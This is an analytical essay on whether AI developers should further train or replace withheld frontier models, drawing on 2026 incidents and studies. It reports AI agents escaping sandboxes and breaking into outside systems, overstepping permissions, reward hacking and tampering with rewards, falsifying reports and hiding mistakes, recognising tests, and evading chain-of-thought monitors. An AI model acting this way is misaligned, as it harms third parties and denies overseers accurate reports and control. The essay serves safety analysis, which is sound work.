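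On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Tom's Hardware, or two hours, according to California, before engineers stopped it. The conversation with the chatbot was a trivial harm, but such a delay in stopping a run known to have gone wrong matters a great deal if the next run involves a more capable model.

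### What the large numbers count

Two much larger figures circulated in the autumn, and it is easy to misread both.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it develops and tests models. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", as quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases OpenAI itself reported to the state, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

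By the state's count, OpenAI had disclosed 27 of its 80 losses of control when the suit began, so the public has no description of the rest. California may not have much more information, since its attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Some of the 80 could be as minor as an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid. No court has tested the allegations.

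The other figure comes from Mills (2026), *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Her unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This very broad category includes failed as well as successful attempts, and some incidents came from tests designed to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

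The total is also less surprising given how much testing the companies do. If they did 400,000 runs and 5 per cent produced an incident, there would be 20,000 incidents. The run count and the rate are hypothetical, but Mills's sources spoke of hundreds of thousands of runs or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, which Anthropic had designed so that escape was the only way to complete the task. A failed attempt like that could count towards Mills's total without being the kind of loss of control that OpenAI reported to California.

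Neither figure is much use for estimating the harm from further training, because neither separates serious cases from trivial ones. There have probably been more serious cases than outsiders know about. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

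### Bad tests or dangerous models?

The developers and some outside experts put much of the blame on the tests. To find out how well a model can hack, OpenAI and Anthropic remove some of its guardrails, including those that would make it refuse. The models then broke into real systems while trying to complete their assigned security tests, "rather than going completely rogue", according to *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026). Experts told Axios that the weaknesses in the test environments were preventable. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) traces misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single testing firm, Irregular. If this is right, better test environments should prevent most repeats. Some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, according to Mills.

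Critics accept most of these facts but still blame the companies. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), cybersecurity researchers say that developers who remove a model's guardrails could do more to seal the test environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

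OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It added, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it is not reassuring about further training, because it means the problem is common to the industry.

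The critics seem to have the better argument on the narrower question of whether to build a successor. A developer has to train and test a dangerous model somewhere, so the quality of its test environments is part of the risk of having the model. Even if the developer can truthfully blame an incident on a flaw in a test environment, people who could be harmed would still want to know about those environments before it builds a more capable model.

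The September event happened during ordinary training on search tasks, so it is also hard to explain as a hacking test with the guardrails off. It came after OpenAI had announced that it was strengthening its security. One minor event, which OpenAI detected quickly, doesn't show that the new measures were useless, but it is evidence that the problem wasn't limited to one badly run test in July.

Still, none of these incidents was a catastrophe. The known damage is roughly that agents broke into several organisations and exposed some private data. In the July case, they seem to have been after a better test score. California's warning about attacks on power grids and hospitals concerns what could happen. Some of the models involved were already available to customers, so the incidents are better evidence about testing powerful agents in general than about withheld models in particular. But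 they do show that a model can affect the public even while its developer withholds it.

### Spoiled research

A model that its developer uses for research can also do harm without accessing an outside system. METR warned that agents might sabotage AI research, and Apollo Research was concerned about what would happen if a company relied on a misaligned model for much of its AI development.

Suppose a company asks a model it has judged too dangerous to release to write the tests for its successor. The model writes a test that misses a fault, so the researchers see a good result and train the successor without correcting the fault. They then give the successor even more of the research, including the next set of tests. By the time anyone looks for the original error, several models may depend on it.

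Sabotage like this could matter even if it were rare, and rare sabotage is hard to catch. If an agent spoils 5 tasks out of 1,000 and researchers check a random 5 per cent of the tasks, the chance that they miss all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, even if they spot every spoiled task they check. They would need to check almost half of the tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

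Nobody has shown that anything like this happened in the 2026 incidents. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI has disclosed that its models covered up mistakes and made up data. Invented data can ruin an experiment whatever the reason for it, so this is already a problem for a company that relies on models for research. But the behavior looks more like an attempt to hide failures than a plan to influence the next model, which is closer to what deliberate sabotage would require.

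Models have also been observed spoiling research by cheating on tests. An agent that finds the answers to a hacking test gets a score that no longer measures its hacking ability. This error probably makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer becomes more careful. Cheating on an alignment test could make a dangerous model look safe, and the developer might then train its successor because of the false result.

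The lack of documented sabotage is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed sabotage. The agents in July left thousands of recoverable actions, which doesn't suggest much skill at concealment, but investigators can only describe the cases they find. Mills also reports, again from unnamed sources, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a "cover story". If that is accurate, the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence that no sabotage happened than it would have been a year or two ago.

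### Power from abilities that nobody else knows about

A perfectly obedient model could still be dangerous if only a handful of people knew what it could do. They could use a model that could break into most computer systems to spy on rivals or officials who did not know they needed better defences. They could use one that greatly accelerated research to build a lead before any government had considered how to respond. METR worried that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and doubted that society would want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use it.

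This too is only an argument so far, since the incidents of 2026 include no case of a developer using a hidden model to gain political power. But some of the conditions for it exist. Mills's sources say that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. She also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, with help from a Claude model that the company had not released. This indicates how far an internal model can be ahead of what everyone else has, though using it for a public proof is hardly a sign of a secret plan.

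OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. Withholding a model from the public while continuing to use it is in tension with that view. Withholding may still be right when the danger of misuse is high enough, but the developer should then count the extra power it gains as a drawback.

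Telling the public about a model can reduce that drawback without giving anyone access to it. METR's example was an image generator without safeguards, which can produce a realistic picture of almost anything. People who know such a system exists can be suspicious of pictures they see, even if they never use it. This works less well for hacking, because a hospital that hears about the danger still has to find and repair its own security flaws. A thief may also learn from the disclosure which company has a model worth stealing. METR answered that developers could wait before announcing a dangerous ability, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in someone else's software.

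## Does further training make a dangerous model safer?

More training can raise or lower these dangers, depending on the kind of training. A developer with a withheld model can train it to behave better, make it more capable with more RL, pretrain a new base model, or use the withheld model to produce data, code or grades for its successor. Each affects ability and behaviour differently, and there is much better evidence about the effects of some than others.

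### Training the model to behave better

In alignment training, a developer rewards a model for desired behaviour, such as admitting that a task is unfinished, or trains it on examples of that behaviour. This should leave the model's abilities roughly unchanged.

Claude Mythos Preview is an encouraging case. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single test job and it ended everyone's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. On rare occasions it broke a rule and then hid what it had done. Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved versions from before some of Anthropic's most effective training changes. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version, though it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

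Later Claude models also improved. Anthropic has found a fourth break-in since disclosing three in July, and it rebuilt the one by Mythos 5 as a simulation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in the simulation about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Adding more alignment tasks to RL also reduced "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Thirty per cent is still a lot, and Anthropic was unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

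Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do this kind of repair work themselves. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

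The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Raising a model from 40 to 70 out of 100, for example, would score one half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if the method brings no improvement on even one test, so an agent could not get a high score by doing well on a single test.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because each human idea was tried only once, while the agents' figure is the best of many results.

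A smaller experiment more closely resembled the situation of a developer with a withheld model. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and had Sonnet 5 produce alignment training data for it. After about 60 hours, the best dataset, which had roughly 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

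These are good results for faults that someone already knows how to measure, but the agents could not work on faults that had no test. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on faults that only appear over days of work, and worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Most importantly for withheld models, they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks. A developer that fixes a withheld model and then builds a stronger one from it would be relying on the improvements to last through that training.

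Better behaviour also doesn't guarantee lower risk. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and its greatest alignment risk so far, and compares the model to a mountain guide. A careful expert can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the expert for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, its methods are harder to follow, and people tend to supervise it less. In its April risk update, Anthropic said it used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model.

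Suppose alignment training halves the rate at which a model takes reckless actions per task, and staff respond by giving it three times as many unsupervised tasks. The number of reckless actions then rises by half. The developer can avoid this by not giving the model more unsupervised work as it improves, but would then lose much of the benefit of a more reliable model.

### How reinforcement learning rewards cheating

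More RL meant to improve a model's performance on its tasks can also make it behave worse, because the grader can reward results that look right even when the work behind them is wrong.

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program, and the grader checks only whether the program passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts. Most are honest, and most of those fail. In a few attempts, the model passes the tests without repairing the program, and the grader gives these full marks. Training reinforces these attempts along with the honest successes, so the model cheats more in the next round.

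In a simplified version, the model cheats in 2 per cent of its first attempts. Cheating always passes, and honest work passes 20 per cent of the time. If each round of training multiplies the share of each approach by its pass rate and rescales the shares to total 100 per cent, cheating rises from 2 per cent to 9, then 34, then 72. Real algorithms take much smaller steps, but they shift the shares in the same direction.

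How far cheating spreads depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. If honest work passed 80 per cent of the time, cheating would reach only about 4 per cent after three rounds. If the task were impossible, every attempt that earned a reward would be a cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that, in practice, training environments (tasks together with their tools and graders) contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour when they allow cheating or when a model can't complete them without it.

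The problem could easily get worse with a successor. A more capable model needs harder tasks to learn from and is better at finding flaws in a grader. Mills reports that AI company employees worry about this, including about models that bypass safety guardrails when doing so raises their score.

### From cheating to other bad behaviour

A model that learns tricks for passing coding tests may also learn a more general habit of doing whatever earns a high score, because RL adjusts weights that the model uses for everything. If it learned only the tricks, reward hacking would mostly affect the quality of its code.

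Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, was influential evidence that models that learn to cheat on training tasks can also misbehave more generally. The researchers gave models information about possible cheats, either in their instructions or through invented documents in their training text, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's own RL where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to those tasks.

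Outsiders could not check this directly because they did not have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs.

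The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the four most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of misaligned answers was between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent. One model that had learned about the cheats from documents averaged 12.8 per cent, mostly because it failed a test of whether it would frame a colleague 65 per cent of the time. But a comparison model that had no chance to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. In another version of the experiment, the largest model became less misaligned. Cheating can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour, but these results don't show that it always does.

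A larger experiment found more severe effects. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real RL environments that they knew were open to cheating. In later simulations, the model attacked other companies' systems to get the answers to a test, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

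But the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misaligned action that would earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This makes the worst outcomes look less likely, but a model nearly always has a grader during training and testing, where much of the danger before release arises. The researchers also found it very hard to detect anything wrong with ordinary alignment tests.

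A real training run would not consist entirely of flawed environments, so this experiment shows what could happen if a developer neglected the problem. In the same simulations, Anthropic's production models misbehaved much less.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same habit in a run that nobody had designed to produce it. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on separate sets of invented documents, which made opposite claims about what graders reward. One copy might read that graders like a certain coding style and users dislike it, while the other read the reverse.

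The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style. If one copy used it 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored graders would show almost no gap. The gap tended to grow over the o3 run, while the same measure stayed close to zero for users, company leadership and an invented law.

The late version was also much more likely than the early one to break a promise or falsify a report if it had learned that graders reward finished work over honesty. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use a lot of RL to improve a model's abilities and then check whether it is still honest, because a model like this may behave well in the check for the wrong reason.

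### What happened in real training runs

Anthropic ran into the problem while training Mythos Preview. In February 2026, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved version from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments that had produced them.

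Removing a bad behavior was well worth three days, and the case shows why saved versions are useful. But a developer can go back to one only if it notices the problem in time. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the tendency to reward hack until late in training.

By spring, Anthropic was making new environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed what it had. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in the mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It put these environments back only after fixing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the share of flawed environments may have been higher.

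In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's Saachi Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in both of the areas that kept it from release. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It did improve in persistence.

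One would expect this pattern from RL that rewards finished tasks. A grader can easily see whether a task is finished, but it is much harder to judge whether the model should have stopped to ask. But OpenAI gave no scores with these statements and did not say which part of the training caused the decline, so the case is suggestive at best. Behaviour also doesn't always get worse as ability rises. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol.

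### Starting again with a new base model

A new pretraining run discards any habits that RL put into the withheld model's weights, but the developer usually wants a more capable base model from it. Pretraining lowers log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, but log-perplexity does not measure whether the model will stay within its instructions. The developer still has to do all the later training, on a model that may be better at finding flaws in the training environments.

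There is little direct evidence on whether a fresh start improves behaviour. It might not, because the old model, or others like it, can still influence a new model through the text used to train it. Mythos Preview's training data included text generated by other models. Golechha and colleagues found that training on documents about cheating made two of their four models more misaligned before any RL. However, those documents made up all of the text at that stage, whereas they would be a tiny part of a normal pretraining run.

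A developer can also change a model's design when it starts again, and a new design may be harder to oversee. GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, more by the precedent than by Astra's own reasoning. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow how a model reached its decisions.

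### Getting help from the withheld model

Using a withheld model to make training data can speed up work on its successor, but it may also pass on the model's habits, even through data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this "subliminal learning". According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, although the data contained no reference to them.

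Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Two later papers support this. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters. A student on the same base learned some of this skill from the teacher's answers to other prompts, reaching 59.8 per cent accuracy, 32.5 points better than before. A student on a different base scored 9.5 per cent, no better than before, although it could learn the skill when the researchers taught it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers and found no transfer in either direction between two model families.

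*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, found statistically significant transfer in every pretraining condition it tested, including between models with different starting weights, training text and sizes. These models were small and often from the same family, so they may have had something in common that the other papers' pairs lacked. Papers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it in its title to LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights, and *Beyond Owls* used LoRA.

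Training a shelved model's base on that model's output is probably the worst way to reuse the base. The transfer of traits from one model to another through training data is least disputed when the two share a base, and removing visibly bad examples would not prevent it. OpenAI hopes to do more RL on GPT-6.1 Astra's base, which looks much safer if the company keeps GPT-6.1 Astra's output out of the training data. Going back to the base would then remove habits the model learned in RL, though the same environments could teach them again.

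A liking for cats is much less serious than dishonesty about finished work, and none of these studies showed a serious fault passing between frontier models in this way. The letter-counting result is still worrying because an ability spread. If skill at hacking could spread in the same way, a developer might make a model's successor more dangerous by training it on data unrelated to hacking.

Grading is a more direct way for the withheld model to pass on its faults. If the withheld model tends to overlook unreported failures, its successor earns rewards for not reporting them. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitors stopped the cheating from affecting the reported results, but Chen and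 colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In that study, Sonnet 5 did useful alignment work on a model slightly more capable than itself. This suggests that a developer may not need its most dangerous model for alignment work. An older model with a longer track record could do some of it more safely.

### Would anyone notice?

Bad behaviour is getting harder to detect. Developers rely heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before and between its actions. "Monitorability" is how reliably an observer can detect bad behaviour from this reasoning and the model's actions. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. A system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that when Astra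 misbehaves, its reasoning contains less incriminating information.

Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 60.9 per cent against 16.1 per cent, according to Forkast. OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows more about Astra's abilities than its usual behaviour. The company saw no sign of secret reasoning hidden in ordinary text.

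Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behavior. If a grader sees a model write "I will fake this result" and gives it a low score, the model may stop faking results, or it may only stop writing about it. Developers therefore try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, but Anthropic has failed to do so more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, graders saw the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Anthropic traced the leak to configuration errors and added technical protections.

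Even reasoning that the model writes out in full can mislead a monitor. Golechha and colleagues penalised models for drifting too far from their original behaviour, and found that some learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. During its real break-in, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor over the record, the monitor missed the incident because this reasoning misled it.

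Models are also getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that over one training run in 2025, the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Some of that rise could come from a change in what the model writes down rather than in what it suspects. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test without writing so in about 29 per cent of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The two results measure different things in different models, so they don't form a trend.

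A model can look safer after further training just because it recognises more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate is about 7.9 per cent, almost a fifth lower, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

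Recognition on that scale could not explain the whole improvement from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models. To fall from 80 per cent to 30 per cent only by behaving well when they recognised a test, the newer models would have had to do so in more than 60 per cent of the runs where Mythos 5 would have caused harm. They also took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so recognition may have made them look worse in this test. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

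Anthropic's normal pre-release audits had found no sign that Mythos 5 was capable of such severe misbehaviour. A developer checking a retrained model could miss something similar.

### Which kinds of training the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for training a withheld model to behave better. This training has reduced known faults in several models, and it doesn't have to make them more dangerous. The developer should not give the model more freedom just because its scores have improved, and should use tests that played no part in the training. If the developer later does more RL to improve the model's abilities, it needs to test for the old faults again. If a model was withheld because people might misuse it, training can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the dangerous skill.

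More RL to improve ability is much harder to defend, especially for a model withheld over misalignment, because it makes the model more capable and can strengthen the fault that kept it from release. It is more reasonable if the developer has vetted the environments first, keeps graders away from the model's reasoning, and is willing to discard days or weeks of training when something goes wrong. Anthropic's three-day reversal shows that discarding training is possible, but vetting can easily fall behind, as the company's April freeze showed.

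A new pretraining run may be the better choice if a fault seems deeply embedded. The main argument for it is that it leaves the faulty model behind, but there is little evidence about how the new model would turn out. The developer would have to fix the environments that caused the fault before reusing them, choose a design it can still monitor, and have adequate security in place before the new model exists. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

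Having a misaligned model help build its successor is the option the evidence supports least, particularly when the two share a base model. If a developer does it anyway, people or a more trusted model should check its work, and the misaligned model should not grade the tests used to decide whether its successor is safe.

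## Why do developers build the successor, and are the reasons good?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't deny that building a more capable model is dangerous, but they argue that not building it would be worse or that the benefits are worth the risk. Their reasons are better than critics often admit, but several of them support only a smaller step than building a successor, such as making more use of the company's existing model.

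### A rival will build it anyway

Anthropic has argued since its early years that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so developers who care about safety should be at the front. This argument influenced its decision in February 2026 to drop a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The company said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. At its strongest, the argument is that one developer can't prevent a dangerous model from existing by stopping, because somebody less careful will build it first, and the careful developer will by then be too far behind to influence what happens.

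A simple game shows why two developers, A and B, might both keep training even if neither likes the result. Each chooses whether to stop or to train a successor. The scores are invented and show how good each developer considers each outcome, with A's score first. Higher is better.

| | B stops | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A trains | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by training and 3 by stopping. If B trains, A gets 2 by training and 1 by stopping. Whatever B does, A does better by training, and the same is true for B. So both train and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

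The result depends on the payoff of 4, which is right only if a developer gains by building the successor alone. That is doubtful if the successor might escape its developer's control. If each 4 were 2.5 instead, A would do better to stop when its rival stops, since 3 is more than 2.5, but would still do better to train when its rival trains. Each developer would then prefer to stop if it were sure that the other had stopped.

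These scores cover only the developers' interests, and everyone else cares more about the total risk. Suppose A's successor has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and B's has a 6 per cent chance. If both companies train and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.96 × 0.94), or about 9.8 per cent. If A stops and B carries on as before, it falls to 6 per cent, so the world is safer even though B still builds its model. A's decision would make things worse only if B's own risk rose above 9.8 per cent, perhaps because B hired A's engineers and sped up. B's risk could also fall, since B would have less reason to hurry and fewer of A's ideas to copy.

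The competition argument is much stronger if nearly all the danger comes from whichever developer first builds a system powerful enough to dominate the others. If A has a 70 per cent chance of being first, the risk is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 6), or 4.6 per cent. If A alone stops, B is certain to be first, and the risk rises to 6 per cent.

The incidents of 2026 fit the first calculation, because OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during their own developers' tests, so each company added to the total. The fear that one company will use AI to automate research and pull far ahead fits the second. A developer that cites competition as a reason should say which danger it means, because the answer can reverse the conclusion.

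How long a lead lasts also matters. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI seems to have needed less time. It gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating on 1 September, less than five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, though the two companies don't measure hacking ability on the same scale.

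The gap to models that anyone can use may be shorter still for some tasks. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an April essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. Reproducing a finding is easier than making it, because the researchers already know there is something to find. But the gap matters a lot for misuse, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

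Short leads are a good reason to doubt that one company could stop for a year and stay in front, but a much weaker reason against a shorter stop. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would use up only about 6 per cent of a six-month lead, and a developer that far ahead could stop for three months and still be ahead. If the point of leading is to make AI safer, the developer has to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also worry about each other as rivals, so each successor that one trains gives the other another reason to train its own.

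### Safety research needs the most capable models

Anthropic has also long argued that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. The record of the past year supports this, because researchers couldn't have learned much about a model that recognises tests or evades monitors by studying models too weak to do either.

A researcher quoted by Mills warned that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many current methods of control will stop working. Someone who believes this has a reason to want the stronger model, because methods that work on current models may fail on it. They also have a reason to fear building it, because the developer would have the model before having a method that worked.

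Researchers also don't appear to have run out of things to learn from the models they already have. A withheld model is by definition very capable, and if the developer withheld it over misalignment, it has at least one serious fault that nobody has fixed. Chen and colleagues got useful results from small open models, and from having Claude Sonnet 5 work on a model slightly more capable than itself.

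Without limits, the research argument would always justify building another model, because the next model will always have problems that the present one lacks. Defenders can correctly reply that research on an old model loses its value if the rest of the industry moves on, but that makes the research argument depend on the one about competition. By itself, the need for research justifies a small increase in capability after researchers have studied the present model, with the new model kept for study. It doesn't justify putting the successor straight to work on the company's code.

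### Defenders need a head start

The developers' most testable reason is the one behind Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued in April that skills like Mythos Preview's would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, so defenders needed to find and fix the flaws in their software first.

By 22 May, about 50 partner organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

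Anthropic published much larger figures in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found about 5,500 more. Over 33,000 of these were critical or high in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released over 9,300 patches. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, though a single patch can repair several.

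The record of repairs is most detailed for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a public dashboard, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the totals from May. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model reports, before anyone has checked it.

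| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviews by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed flaws | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from about 6 per cent to 12, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released about 100 patches a month over this period. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. If half the backlog were false alarms, the rest would still take nearly two years.

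In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to the 90 days maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. That no longer explains the delay for flaws it reported before August. Its other explanations are more plausible. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so the totals probably miss some patches. Many maintainers are also overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

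Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, makes harsher claims about the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's figure of 629 is probably the better estimate, since it covers every patch the company knows of, and Anthropic keeps the details of many flaws confidential until a waiting period ends. Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence either way, because attackers may ignore a flaw if it is useless to them or if defenders fixed it first.

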